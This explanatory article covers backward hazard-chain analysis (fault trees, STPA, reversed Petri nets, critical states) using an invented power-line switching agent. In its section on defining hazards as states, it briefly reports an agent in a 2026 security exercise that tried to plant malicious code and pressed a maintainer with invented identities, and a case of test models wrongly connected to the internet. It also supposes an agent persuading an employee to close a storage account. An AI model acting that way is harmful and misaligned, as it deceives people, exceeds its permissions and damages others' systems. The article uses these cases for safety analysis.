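# Tracing hazards backward in systems where people and partly predictable AI agents act together

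## Losses, hazards and a small example system

In hazard analysis, safety engineers look for the causes of an accident before it happens, so that they can remove those causes from the design or control them while the system runs. Hazard-chain analysis starts with a dangerous state that a system must never enter, such as two aircraft flying too close together, and works backward to the ordinary states and events that could lead to it. It is a family of methods that includes backward search through all the states a system can be in, fault trees (diagrams that break an unwanted event down into combinations of causes) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which traces hazards to the actions of the people and programs that control a system.

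Fault trees date from a 1961 Bell Labs study of the Minuteman missile, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Traditional Hazard Analysis*. Machines then did harm mostly by breaking, and their operators mostly followed written procedures. Leveson (2026) observes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that software, by contrast, seldom breaks and more often does exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. Operators now spend more time supervising automatic controllers than working the process themselves. Leveson expects AI in process control to make these difficulties worse.

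### Losses and hazards

A loss is an outcome that the people concerned find unacceptable. In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) give deaths, damage to property, pollution, a failed mission and a leak of sensitive information as examples, but they let the system's stakeholders (its users, producers, customers and operators) decide what counts as a loss. In a kitchen, the loss could be a scalded child but not a careless cook, because the description of a loss should not specify its causes.

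A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if the conditions around it are unfavourable. For example, a pan of boiling water with its handle sticking out over the edge of the stove is a hazard, even though it will hurt nobody if the water cools before a child comes within reach.

That gap between hazard and accident is part of the definition. If a chemical plant releases toxic material, Leveson and Thomas point out, the wind may carry it away from everyone nearby. The release is a hazard all the same, since a different wind would carry it into a town. The blog post Entropic Thoughts' *Hazardous States and Accidents* puts the relation into a formula:

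H ∧ E ⇔ A

Here H means that the system is in a hazardous state, E that the conditions around it are unfavourable, and A that an accident occurs. Read from left to right, the formula means that a hazard together with unfavourable conditions produces an accident, which agrees with the handbook. Read from right to left, it means that no accident occurs without a hazard. This is a stronger claim, and it holds only if the analyst's list of hazards is complete. An accident that begins in an unlisted state shows that the list is incomplete.

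The same post describes an airliner that landed with less than 30 minutes of fuel left. Airlines plan for jets to land with at least 30 minutes of fuel, and below that level further bad luck is enough to cause a crash. The flight had therefore entered a hazardous state and left it without an accident. The press reported the landing, but many people did not think it was newsworthy, because the aircraft had a reserve and used it when needed.

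Analysts draw the line at the hazard because a system's designers have some control over it. The designers of a nuclear power station can do something about a release of radioactive material, but they cannot control the wind and may have no say in where the nearest city lies. An organisation that counts only its accidents, and ignores hazards that caused no harm, is relying on conditions it does not control.

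Leveson's 2026 definition describes a hazardous state as one "for which there are conditions under which a loss can occur". Taken literally, this covers almost every useful machine in operation. Any aircraft in flight can crash, for example. Leveson and Thomas add the requirement that a hazard must be a state the system should never enter. An aircraft has to fly to do its work, so being in flight is not a hazard, but being closer to another aircraft than the minimum separation is. Someone therefore has to judge which states the system can do without, because inspecting the machinery can't determine this.

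### States, events and chains

The state of a system is the set of values, at one moment, of everything the analysis tracks. If an analysis of the kitchen tracks only whether the stove is on and whether the pan's handle points outward, the kitchen has four possible states. The pan's colour is not part of the state because the analysis does not track it.

An initial state is one in which the system may start or normally operates, for instance with the stove off and the handle pointing inward. An event is a step that changes the state, such as the cook lighting the stove. A person, an AI agent, a machine or the environment can take this step. An event chain is a sequence of events that leads from an initial state to a hazard. For example, the cook lights the stove, then turns the handle outward to make room for a second pan.

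Leveson and Thomas describe an industrial chain of events that ends in a loss. Moisture gets into a metal tank and corrodes it, the weakened metal gives way under the operating pressure, the tank ruptures, and flying fragments injure people or damage equipment. A chain that leads to a hazard can stop at the rupture, because whether anyone is in the path of the fragments depends on the surroundings.

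Computer scientists use the same notions in a stricter form. *Model checking* is the automatic examination of a system's possible states. *Revisiting Assumptions Ordering in CAR-Based Model Checking* (2024) defines a system in the usual way, with variables, a set of initial states, and a relation that determines which states can follow which. The system is safe with respect to a stated property if the property holds in every state reachable from an initial state. A single reachable state that violates the property makes the system unsafe, however unlikely that state is. The check covers only the variables in the model, so if the analyst of the kitchen left out the pan's handle, searching the kitchen's states will not reveal the hazard involving the pan.

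### People, machines and AI agents

A sociotechnical system consists of people, organisations and machines whose joint behaviour determines whether a loss occurs. Leveson and Thomas describe one on the coast of Washington State, where car ferries link the islands to the mainland. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars during the crossing. Nobody could drive them off, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device had worked as its makers intended, and someone who examined only the cars or only the ferries would have had no reason to expect trouble.

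Some writers on AI draw the same lesson. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common score for classifier accuracy, argues that reliable components do not make a safe whole, and that people who assess AI should study full sociotechnical systems, as others have studied Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) uses STPA because organisational, human and technical factors contribute to risk together. Both papers argue from experience with older technology, so they give more reason to try system-level methods on AI than evidence of how well those methods work there.

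An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to take in information and acts on its surroundings without a person choosing each step. An everyday example is an assistant that reads its user's email and books appointments. Bellay, Balint and colleagues argue that much effort has gone into making models behave reliably and less into fitting agents safely into critical systems. They propose borrowing from the practices that keep human work safe.

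A human operator is a person who acts on the system while it runs. A car's driver is still an operator after switching on the lane-keeping assistant, although the job has changed from steering to watching. Leveson holds that operators in such supervisory jobs make mistakes because they are confused about the state the system is in, not simply because of random slips.

### Forward and backward analysis

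Forward analysis starts from an event and traces what follows, while backward analysis starts from a hazard and traces what could have come before it. Engineers often call these directions *inductive* and *deductive*, as *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) does. In *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) use the plainer terms "forward-stepping" and "backward-stepping".

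The MIT notes illustrate forward analysis with a bridge crane. If the bearings of the main hoist motor are defective, the motor stops and the crane can no longer raise its load, but the brake holds the load in place, so the fault is not dangerous. Forward analysis suits questions like this one, about what a particular fault does. It also suits protective equipment. An event tree, a branching diagram first used for nuclear power stations in 1967, can start from a burst pipe and follow what happens as each barrier holds or fails. Event trees take effort because the analyst needs a new one for every initiating event. Failure modes and effects analysis, the method used in the crane example, examines components one by one. It can fill thousands of pages with important and unimportant failures alike, and it does not consider failures in combination.

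The notes illustrate backward analysis with a classroom story about the Washington Monument. The stone is disintegrating because the staff use harsh chemicals to clean off pigeon droppings. The pigeons come for the spiders, the spiders for the gnats, and the gnats for the lights that go on at dusk. The remedy is to switch the lights on later. A forward analysis would probably not have started with the lighting schedule and ended at the stone. But the story is too simple as a model of the method because it gives only one cause at each step. Pigeons may have other reasons to visit a monument, and a thorough backward analysis has to collect every state and event that could come just before the one being examined.

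Lecture slides from the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam (HPI, 2013) compare an analyst working backward from a hazard to Sherlock Holmes, who has the evidence and must reconstruct the events that led to the crime. The analyst reasons in the same direction but looks for every sequence of events that could lead to the hazard, whereas Holmes looks only for the one that happened.

Backward analysis examines only what bears on the chosen hazard, so it reveals nothing about hazards that nobody chose. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a fault tree does not model all the ways a system can fail. It covers only those causes of its own top event that the analyst considers realistic.

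In a complete model with a finite number of states, forward and backward searches must give the same answer about whether the system can get from an initial state to a hazard, because a path between two states exists whichever end the search starts from. The searches differ in what else the analyst learns and in how much work goes into irrelevant paths. When people build the model by judgement and cannot list every state, the starting point also affects which possibilities they think of.

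STPA fits the backward description only loosely. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes it as a method that treats safety as a problem of control instead of tracing everything to broken components. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, lists a "top-down approach, not a backward search" among his goals for the step that looks for causes. *Top-down* means from a broad description to a detailed one, while *backward* means from later to earlier. STPA belongs in the family because analysts begin with losses and hazards and look for how they could come about, even though they do not retrace events in order of time.

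### The switching example

The switching example is an invented system, small enough to write out in full. A crew repairs a power line. An AI agent, called the switching agent, can cut and restore the current to the line. The agent cannot see the crew and has only a record of whether the crew is on the line.

The system's state consists of whether the line is live or dead, whether the crew is on or off the line, and whether the record reads "on" or "off". This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states.

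| Line | Crew | Record | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| live | off | off | initial state; record correct |
| live | off | on | record wrong |
| live | on | off | hazard; record wrong |
| live | on | on | hazard; record correct |
| dead | off | off | record correct |
| dead | off | on | record wrong |
| dead | on | off | record wrong |
| dead | on | on | record correct |

In the initial state, the line is live, nobody is working on it, and the record is right. The loss to prevent is the electrocution of a crew member. The hazard is a live line with the crew on it. This covers two of the eight states, one with a correct record and one with an incorrect record, because the current is equally dangerous in both. The loss occurs only if someone also touches the conductor or comes too close to it. Some real crews have the equipment to work on live lines, but this one does not, so the system never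 needs to enter a hazardous state.

Five events change the state, one at a time.

| Event | Who takes it | Effect | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| isolate | agent | a live line becomes dead | none |
| energise | agent | a dead line becomes live | only if the record reads "off" |
| crew enters | crew | the crew goes from off the line to on it | only if the line is dead |
| crew leaves | crew | the crew goes from on the line to off it | none |
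| report | crew | the record changes to match where the crew is | none |

The two rules are behavioural assumptions, which are statements the analysis relies on about what a person or an AI agent will or will not do in a given state. Nothing physical enforces them. The switch will close whenever the agent sends the command, regardless of what is in the record, and a crew member can climb a live line. The example leaves out safeguards that a real electricity company would add, such as a padlock on the open switch and a cable connecting the dead line to earth.

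The model does not track elapsed time. After any event, the next can be any other event that the current state and the rules permit. The crew's report is a separate event from entering or leaving the line, and no rule fixes how soon the report must follow.

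## Tracing backward from a hazard through states and events

To find out whether the crew in the switching example can end up on a live line, an analyst could start from the initial state and try one sequence of events after another. In a backward search, the analyst instead starts from the hazardous states and collects every state from which one permitted event leads into them. The analyst then collects the states one event before those, and continues until the initial state is reached or no new states appear.

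### The predecessor set and the search

The predecessor set of a set of states X consists of all states from which one permitted event leads into X. In symbols:

Pre(X) = { s : s → s′ for some s′ in X }

The arrow means that a permitted event takes the system from state s to state s′. An event that a rule forbids in s does not count. One event is enough to put s in the set, even if every other event leads somewhere harmless, and it makes no difference who takes the event or how likely it is. (Analysts use a stricter definition when one party can block another party's moves toward the hazard.)

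The search builds up a set B, which at first contains only the hazardous states H:

B₀ = H

Bᵢ₊₁ = Bᵢ ∪ Pre(Bᵢ)

After i rounds, B contains exactly the states from which the system can reach the hazard in i events or fewer. So if the initial state first appears in round three, the shortest chain has three events. If the analyst records which event leads from each new state toward the hazard, they can then read the whole chain in forward order.

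In a finite model, the search always ends. The set B never shrinks, so each round either adds at least one state or leaves B unchanged. Once a round leaves B unchanged, all later rounds will too. In a model with N states, at most N rounds can add states. In the switching example, two of the eight states are hazardous from the start, so at most six rounds can add any.

If the search ends without reaching the initial state, no chain of events of any length leads from it to the hazard. Such a chain would start outside the final set B and finish inside it, so one of its events would cross from outside to inside. But the state just before that event would be a predecessor of B, and the search would already have added it to B.

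Continuously changing quantities, such as aircraft altitude and tank pressure, give a system infinitely many states, so the argument that the search must end no longer holds. Neogi's (2002) MIT doctoral thesis, *Hazard Elimination Using Backwards Reachability Techniques in Discrete and Hybrid Models*, describes model checkers for such systems that run the same loop with the same two stopping conditions. To tell whether a round has added anything, the program must compare two regions of states, and a tiny numerical error can make an old region look new. The search is guaranteed to end only in special cases, such as when the only continuous quantities are clocks that all run at the same rate.

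### The first trace of the switching example

Here the agent and the crew both follow their rules. Each state below lists the line, the crew and the record, in that order.

| Round | States added | Event that leads toward the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (live, on, off) and (live, on, on) | these are the hazard |
| 1 | (dead, on, off) | energise |
| 2 | (dead, off, off) | crew enters |
| 3 | (live, off, off), the initial state | isolate |
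| 3 | (dead, off, on) | report |
| 4 | (live, off, on) | isolate or report |
| 4 | (dead, on, on) | crew leaves |

In round one, the analyst asks what could have led to a live line with the crew on it. The crew's rule forbids stepping onto a live line. The line could have become live with the crew already on it, but the agent's rule permits this only if the record reads "off". A report could also have changed the record while the crew was on a live line, but then the system was already in the hazard. The only non-hazardous predecessor is therefore (dead, on, off), where the line is dead and the crew is on it, but the record wrongly reads "off".

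This state has one new predecessor. The crew must have entered while the record read "off", because a report from a crew on the line would have changed the record to "on". The agent isolated the line just before the crew entered, and the state before that is the initial state. The shortest chain is isolate, crew enters, energise, with no report between the last two events.

Every party in this chain followed its rule, and nothing malfunctioned. The crew went onto a dead line, and the agent restored the current when the record read "off". But neither the crew's rule, which concerns the line, nor the agent's rule, which concerns the record, guarantees that the record is right when the agent acts on it.

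The initial state appears in round three, so an analyst who only wants to know whether the hazard can occur could stop there. Round four adds (dead, on, on), the state in which the crew is on a dead line and has reported it. The agent cannot energise the line from this state, and it looks like the safest one for repairs. But if the crew leaves for lunch, reports leaving, and comes back without reporting again, the system is then one event away from the hazard. After round four the set contains all eight states, so the hazard can be reached from every state in the system.

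### Reversing a Petri net

An analyst can list eight states by hand, but a larger system needs a compact description from which a program can generate the states. That description has to cover people and machinery as well as software. Leveson, who later co-wrote the STPA handbook, and Stolzy used Petri nets for this in *Analyzing Safety and Fault Tolerance Using Time Petri Nets*. Their *Safety Analysis Using Petri Nets* appeared at a symposium on fault-tolerant computing in 1985 and as a journal article with the same title in 1987.

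A Petri net is a diagram of conditions and events. Circles, called places, stand for conditions such as "the gate is up". Bars, called transitions, stand for events such as "the gate comes down". A token in a place means that its condition holds, and the distribution of tokens over all the places, called the marking, is the state of the system. Arrows run from places to transitions and from transitions to places. A transition can fire if each of its input places holds enough tokens. It then takes tokens from its input places and puts tokens in its output places:

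new tokens in p = old tokens in p − arrows from p to t + arrows from t to p

Here p is any place and t is the transition that fires. In a Petri net of the switching example, "energise" would take a token from the place "line dead" and put one in "line live". It would also need a token in "record off", which it would take and immediately put back, since restoring the current does not alter the record.

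Leveson and Stolzy search backward by reversing every arrow, so that inputs become outputs and outputs become inputs. The reversed "energise" moves the token from "line live" back to "line dead", again only if there is a token in "record off". The analyst puts the tokens where they would be in the hazard and runs the reversed net like any other. Leveson and Stolzy prove that the original net can get from the initial state to the hazard if and only if the reversed net can get from the hazard to the initial state. This holds because each reversed firing undoes one original firing, so a whole chain can be undone one event at a time.

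Their example is a railway crossing. A train signals its approach, a controller orders the gate down, the gate comes down, and the train passes through and signals that it has left. The hazard is a train in the crossing with the gate up. Nothing else about the state matters, so the analyst marks the remaining places "don't care" and fills them in only when a backward step requires it. One partly specified state can stand for many full ones, just as "line live, crew on" covers both hazardous states of the switching example.

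The search showed that the first design of the crossing was unsafe even when every part worked properly. The train could enter before the controller had dealt with the approach signal, or after the controller had given its order but before the gate had moved.

To reverse the net, the analyst has to ignore timing. Time limits can rule out states but never create new ones, so ignoring them won't hide a hazard. It can, however, produce chains that could never happen, for example because the train is always too far away to arrive before the gate is down. The analyst can then trace the chain forward with the time limits restored, or assume it is possible and change the design. For the crossing, the time limits rule out the hazard if the train's shortest possible journey to the crossing takes longer than the controller's slowest response and the gate's slowest descent combined.

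Gill's (1990) master's thesis on military aircraft and weapons software, *Safety Analysis of Heterogeneous-Multiprocessor Control System Software*, combines these nets with fault trees. The analyst can use the net to check whether the system can get from its starting state to a combination of causes in the tree. Gill gives a procedure for converting each diagram into the other, but insists that the analyst's experience must still direct the work.

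### Why a full backward search can be large

A backward search is often smaller than a forward one because it ignores everything that has no bearing on the hazard. But it doesn't account for which states the system can reach from its start, so it also collects states that could lead to the hazard but that the system never enters. In the switching example, each search collects all eight states.

In a Petri net, the backward search can be infinite, because an event that uses up tokens creates them when reversed. For example, a net might model a pump that must never run dry, with one token for each litre in its tank. If the tank starts with one litre, the forward search finds two states, one litre and empty. A search backward from the empty tank adds a litre each time it reverses the pumping event, so it reaches one litre, two litres, three litres and so on without end.

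Leveson and Stolzy state that the backward graph (the complete map of states and events that the backward search produces) can be larger than the forward one only when the hazard is unreachable. The pump is a counterexample, because its backward graph is larger even though its tank can run dry. The analyst can avoid building the larger graph by stopping as soon as the initial state appears, which takes one step here. But the analyst cannot stop early if the initial state never appears, which is the case where they hope to prove the design safe. Neogi says only that the backward graph may be larger.

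### Critical states

Leveson and Stolzy avoid the size problem by stopping the backward trace well before the initial state. They divide states into high-risk ones, which can lead to unacceptable losses, and low-risk ones. A critical state is a low-risk state from which one path leads to a high-risk state and another to a low-risk state. If the system starts in a low-risk state and can reach the hazard, there must be a critical state on the way, possibly the initial state itself. Otherwise every run would lead to a high-risk state, and the designers would have to redesign the system.

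The analyst works backward from the hazard only until reaching a state where one possible event leads toward the hazard and another leads to a low-risk state. The analyst then changes the design so that the system cannot take the path toward the hazard. Looking one event ahead is enough to identify the low-risk alternative. If that alternative leads to a hazard later, another round of the same procedure will find and block that path.

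In the switching example, the fork is one step before the hazard, at (dead, on, off). From that state, energising the line leads to the hazard, while a report or the crew's departure leads to a harmless state. The analyst examines one non-hazardous state instead of six.

Neogi gives another example, in which a gambler bets a dollar against a bank on each toss of a coin. For the bank, the hazard is bankruptcy, and the critical state is having one dollar left, because the next toss can either bankrupt it or move it away from bankruptcy. The number of possible states grows with the amount of money in play, but finding the critical state takes only one backward step. A real bank would act before its capital fell that low, so Neogi suggests treating any amount under, say, $100 as hazardous.

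Leveson and Stolzy often block a branch with an interlock, a device that prevents one event until another has happened. The analyst adds a place to the net where the safe event puts a token, and the dangerous event cannot occur without that token. At the crossing, the interlock keeps the train from entering until the gate has come down. A stop signal for the driver could implement this.

The method does not establish whether the system could ever have reached the critical state. Leveson and Stolzy argue that preventing an accident that was never going to happen does no harm. This is right about safety, and the change may even help if an unforeseen fault later makes the chain of events possible. But the change may have other drawbacks, since they concede that a strict order of events can be more than a system needs and that safety devices sometimes interfere with performance.

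With the interlock in place, the system could not reach the hazard as long as every person and component behaved as specified. Leveson and Stolzy then added failures to the net as extra events and searched backward again. They found three failures that could each cause the hazard alone: the train ignores the signal, the gate rises too early, or the controller sends a false command to raise the gate. Failures that can recur without limit would make the search unmanageable, so the analyst can cap their number with a place that holds a fixed supply of tokens.

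The repair for the false command has the controller compare its internal record of the gate with the gate's actual position. If the record reads "down" while the gate is up, the controller lowers the gate. Analysis showed that this repair had its own fault, because just after the controller orders the gate down, the record reads "down" before the gate has finished descending, even though nothing has gone wrong. The controller therefore has to wait longer than the gate's slowest descent before it acts on a mismatch.

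### The Hazard Automaton Reduction Algorithm

Neogi adapted the idea from Petri nets to state machines, in which the analyst describes states and the steps between them directly. The Hazard Automaton Reduction Algorithm takes a state machine, a division of its states into low-risk and high-risk, and one hazardous state. It returns the same machine with some steps removed.

The algorithm starts with the predecessors of the hazardous state. If a predecessor is low-risk, the algorithm deletes the step from it to the hazard. If a predecessor is high-risk, the algorithm treats it as another hazard and examines its predecessors. By definition, every low-risk state in these machines has at least one low-risk successor, so any low-risk state the search reaches is a critical state, and the search need not continue along that path.

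Neogi proves that repeated use of the algorithm makes every identified hazard unreachable if some path of low-risk states leads from the initial state to a final one. Neogi also proves that the algorithm never removes a sequence of events that passes only through low-risk states.

The second result is about the machine on paper, and deleting a step from a diagram is only useful if whoever takes the step can tell when it is forbidden. In the switching example, the algorithm would delete "energise" from (dead, on, off) and leave it in (dead, off, off), where it is harmless. But the agent cannot see the crew, so the two states look identical to it. If it refrains from energising in both, it can never restore the current, because its rule already forbids energising whenever the record reads "on".

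### Backward steps as matrix multiplication

The other half of Neogi's thesis is about how to compute each backward step. The principle is easiest to see in a table with one row and one column for each state. Suppose that the crew in the switching example never reports, so the record stays at "off" and only four states remain. In the table below, a 1 means that some event leads from the row's state to the column's state.

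| From \ to | 1: live, off | 2: dead, off | 3: dead, on | 4: live, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: live, off | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: dead, off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3: dead, on | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4: live, on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

State 4 is the hazard, represented by the column vector (0, 0, 0, 1). Multiplying the matrix by this vector gives (0, 0, 1, 0), so the hazard's only predecessor is state 3. A second multiplication gives (0, 1, 0, 1), which represents state 2 and the hazard itself. A third gives (1, 0, 2, 0). The first entry is not zero, so the search has reached the initial state. The 1 means there is one three-event chain from the initial state to the hazard, and the 2 means there are two such chains from state 3.

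Neogi takes the technique from control engineering, where a standard equation describes how a system changes from one moment to the next:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k)

The vector x describes the system's state at step k, u contains the external inputs, and the matrices A and B determine how the current state and inputs produce the next state. Most of the work is building the matrices. After that, each backward step takes one matrix operation, however far the search has gone.

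Neogi demonstrated the method on two aviation models. The first describes a real altitude switch, which turns on a device when an aircraft descends below 2,000 feet. Neogi assumes that the device is the landing gear. In the hazard, the aircraft is below the threshold, the gear is off, and the switch has not gone into its fault mode. In the critical state, one step earlier, the aircraft is still at or above the threshold and the gear is off. Designers cannot remove the event that leads from this state to the hazard, because aircraft have to descend. Neogi instead requires that whenever the altitude value changes to "below threshold", either the gear turns on or the switch goes into its fault mode. Taken literally, this requirement gives the gear no time to respond, although the switch's specification allows it two seconds.

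The matrix for this model has only 22 rows and 22 columns, because Neogi uses one variable for each value that a component can have, not one for each state of the whole system. The altimeters, the device and the altitude alone can combine in 432 ways. However, a list of possible values does not record which values occur together, and a hazard is usually a combination. In the switching example, if an analyst knows only that the line may be live or dead and that the crew may be on or off it, the possible states could all be harmless (live with the crew off, dead with the crew on) or could include the hazard (live with the crew on). A matrix with one row per state records these combinations but is far larger.

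The second model is of Medium Term Conflict Detection, a program that Eurocontrol was developing to warn air traffic controllers of conflicts up to an hour ahead. Aircraft move continuously, so Neogi groups their positions by risk and inserts an artificial event wherever the risk level changes. The hazard is an aircraft on course into restricted airspace without a warning, and the critical state is the last moment at which a controller's instruction could still turn it away. Neogi describes how to find that moment but does not report a computed value for it. Neogi suggests issuing a warning whenever an aircraft is about to lose its room to manoeuvre, but acknowledges that this would produce many unnecessary warnings. In another MIT thesis, *Implementing a hazard elimination analysis tool for SpecTRM-RL using backwards reachability*, Lu set out to build the method into software.

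### The number of states and the limits of the model

Each yes-or-no variable that an analyst adds to a model doubles the number of states. Three variables give the switching example its eight states, and thirty would give more than a billion. Engineers call this state explosion. Leveson and Stolzy note that, for Petri nets in general, the time and memory needed to decide whether a state is reachable can grow exponentially, although many practical nets are much easier to analyze.

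Searching only for critical states reduces the work when those states lie close to the hazard. Neogi acknowledges that the benefit shrinks as the distance grows, and that the extra work of adding aircraft to the conflict-detection model eventually outweighs it. Other techniques reduce the work by treating different orders of unrelated events as equivalent, or by handling large sets of states together. Analysts can also simplify the model to reduce computation, but this can make the answer less useful.

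Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, compare mathematical verification of self-driving cars with simulated and real road tests. In a suitable model, verification can cover every scenario, which no number of test drives can do. But they rate verification as the least realistic of the three methods, because detailed models quickly become too large to analyse. These ratings are the reviewers' judgement, not measurements, though the trade-off follows directly from the way the number of possible states multiplies as a model gains detail.

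A search that finds no chain shows only that the model contains none. In the switching example, the model marks the line as dead when the agent's switch is open. If a household further down the line runs a generator that feeds current back into it, the crew can be working on a live conductor that the model marks as dead. The search cannot find this chain because no event in the table represents the generator.

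## Choosing the hazards and deciding where to stop

In the switching example, the hazard was given and the system had few enough states to search them all. In a real system, someone has to choose the hazards and decide how far back to follow each chain.

### From losses to a short list

Analysts derive hazards from losses by asking, for each loss, which states of the system would lead to it if conditions were bad enough. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson works through a mission to an icy moon of an outer planet. One loss would be a later mission finding microbes from Earth there and mistaking them for native life. The hazard behind it is contamination of the moon by microbes from the spacecraft. Leveson puts the number of the loss next to each hazard, which makes gaps easier to spot. For example, another loss is harm from Earth microbes to any organisms native to the moon, but no hazard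 has its number, although contamination would clearly lead to it.

The list should be short. According to the same book, even the most complex system seldom has more than a dozen high-level hazards, and Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping them if there are more than about seven to ten. Lists usually grow long because they include causes, such as "brake failure" or "operator is distracted". An analyst who starts from brake failure may never consider a car with good brakes and an incorrect map. The hazard "vehicle too close to an obstacle" covers both cases. Leveson and Thomas also warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the hazard should define what unsafe means.

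Baumgart and Punnekkat, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, list four hazards for a quarry where driverless haulers work near people: a hauler does not keep a safe distance from people, enters a dangerous area, could squeeze somebody, or cannot slow down and stop adequately. These hazards overlap. A hauler about to squeeze somebody is already too close, and it may have got too close because it could not stop adequately. Another competent analyst could easily write a different list for the same quarry.

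Nobody can build the list of hazards by inspecting parts one at a time, because the hazards depend on what surrounds each part. An automatic door can close on someone. In a building, it should also open on request in case of fire. On a train, opening on request is dangerous between stations, yet passengers may need to escape there in an emergency.

### Where the system ends

Whether a condition is part of a hazard or part of the surroundings depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. Leveson's rule is to include whatever the designers have some control over, so the boundary depends on whose control the analyst counts. The designers of a chemical plant usually can't stop a town from growing toward it, but the local government can, through its zoning laws. If the analysis includes the local government, homes built too close to the plant also become a condition to prevent.

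In the switching example, suppose the company that supplies the agent draws the boundary around its own software. It might define the hazard as "the agent energises the line while the record reads 'on'". The agent's rule prevents this, so the supplier would find nothing wrong. But in the chain from the previous section, the record reads "off" while the crew is on the line. The electricity company, whose boundary includes the crew, can find that chain by defining the hazard as a live line with people on it.

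### States instead of actions

Leveson writes that a hazard can be an event or a condition, as long as the analyst is consistent. For the chemical plant, "release of chemicals" and "chemicals in the atmosphere" work equally well. Both describe the whole plant without specifying how the chemicals got out.

A hazard that names one action by one component differs from a hazard that describes a state of the system. Suppose an office asks an AI agent to free up storage space, and the loss to prevent is the destruction of the office's records. An analyst could write the hazard as "agent runs a delete command" or as "records gone with no usable copy".

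| What happens | Agent runs a delete command | Records gone with no usable copy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a temporary file | yes | no |
| The agent deletes the records, but a working backup exists | yes | no |
| The agent overwrites the records and the backup with blank files | no | yes |
| The agent encrypts both and loses the key | no | yes |
| The agent persuades an employee to close the storage account | no | yes |

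Defining a hazard as an action includes harmless cases and misses harmful ones. An analyst could add overwriting and encryption to a list of forbidden actions, but the list would have to anticipate every step an open-ended agent might choose. If the hazard is defined as a state, it also covers routes that nobody listed, because they all end in that state.

The last row of the table is plausible. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a cybersecurity exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute ran in July 2026. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Few people writing a list of forbidden actions would have thought to include inventing colleagues. The institute found unauthorised activity in 10 of 122 runs, but the agents had internet access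 and some safeguards were switched off, so the figure is not a failure rate for ordinary products.

After stating the hazard as a state, the analyst still has to trace the routes to it, and someone has to be able to tell when the system is in that state. For the records, detecting that state means regularly restoring them from the copy to check that the copy works.

### Where a trace can stop

An analyst can always ask for one more cause. For example, a crew forgot to report because it was in a hurry, was in a hurry because it was short-staffed, and was short-staffed because of last year's budget. The analyst has to stop somewhere, and each of the usual stopping points can leave out causes.

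The natural place to stop is an allowed initial state, where the chain is complete, though the analyst may be wrong about how the system starts. In the switching example, suppose the agent's computer restarts while the crew is on a dead line, and the restart resets the record to "off". The system now starts one event away from the hazard. A safeguard that blocks every chain from the initial state the analyst assumed might not block the chain from this one.

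An analyst can also drop a branch because physics or the design excludes one of its events. Physics is the more dependable reason, if the analyst has it right, whereas a padlock on an open switch excludes "energise" only while the padlock is there. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, describes a similar case at the AI developer Anthropic. Its models were supposed to be working in an offline simulation and had been told they were, but because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, the test machines were connected to the live internet. An analyst tracing backward from "agent breaks into an outside company's computer" would probably have dropped the branch, believing the machines had no internet connection.

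The analyst may instead stop at the edge of what the designers can change. This saves effort, but someone else might be able to change the causes beyond that point. *Engineering a Safer World* describes a launch hazard that engineers could control through the spacecraft, the launch pad, the launch procedures or some combination. If the spacecraft's designers look only at the spacecraft, they may accept a heavy compromise in its design when a change to the procedures would have been enough. The analyst should therefore record where each trace stops and the assumption behind stopping there, so that whoever controls the next cause can continue from there.

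### The completeness objection

The main objection to backward tracing concerns the hazards that nobody chose. It runs as follows:

1. Backward tracing finds only chains that lead to hazards somebody has selected.
2. New technology brings hazards that nobody has listed.
3. To show that a system is safe, an analyst must show that no chain leads to any hazard, listed or not.
4. Therefore, backward tracing cannot show that a system built on new technology is safe.

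Premise 1 is true of any search that starts from a chosen set of states. If anything, it is too favorable to such searches, because an analysis can also miss chains that lead to hazards on the list. Baumgart and Punnekkat argue that STPA misses such chains because it examines one control action at a time and overlooks combinations.

Premise 2 is a generalisation, but it has good examples. TCAS, the device that warns pilots of impending collisions, introduced new hazards, such as manoeuvring an aircraft into the ground or causing the pilot to lose control. Its designers considered both, so people can list some new hazards in advance. The premise holds as long as they sometimes miss one. Many hazards that look new are new causes of old hazards, which a well-worded description of the hazardous state already covers.

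Whether premise 3 is true depends on what "safe" means. If "safe" means safe with respect to the listed hazards, as in model checking, the premise is false and the conclusion doesn't follow. Most people who ask whether a system is safe mean more than that.

One reply is that analysts don't pick hazards arbitrarily but derive them from losses, and losses change slowly. New machines rarely bring new ways of being dead. An analyst with a model that includes the losses can even check the derivation with a single backward step. If L is the set of states in which the loss has occurred and H the set of listed hazards, the list is complete for that loss when

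Pre(L) ⊆ H ∪ L

This means the system can enter a loss only from a listed hazard. If the switching example had a state for "crew member electrocuted", the check would succeed, because the system could reach that state only when the crew was on a live line. But the check covers only the losses and events in the model. For example, someone had to think of mistaken microbes before contamination could be derived from them. Leveson concedes that no tools exist for identifying hazards and that the task depends on expertise and subjective judgement.

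Another reply is to add a forward search. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guidewords such as "late", "more" and "as well as" to each part of a design and asks what would follow. Applying "late" to the crew's report leads to the familiar chain. Applying "as well as" to the agent's "isolate" suggests that the agent might also cut off a neighbouring line. If that line supplies a hospital, the team has found a hazard that no backward search from a live line would reveal.

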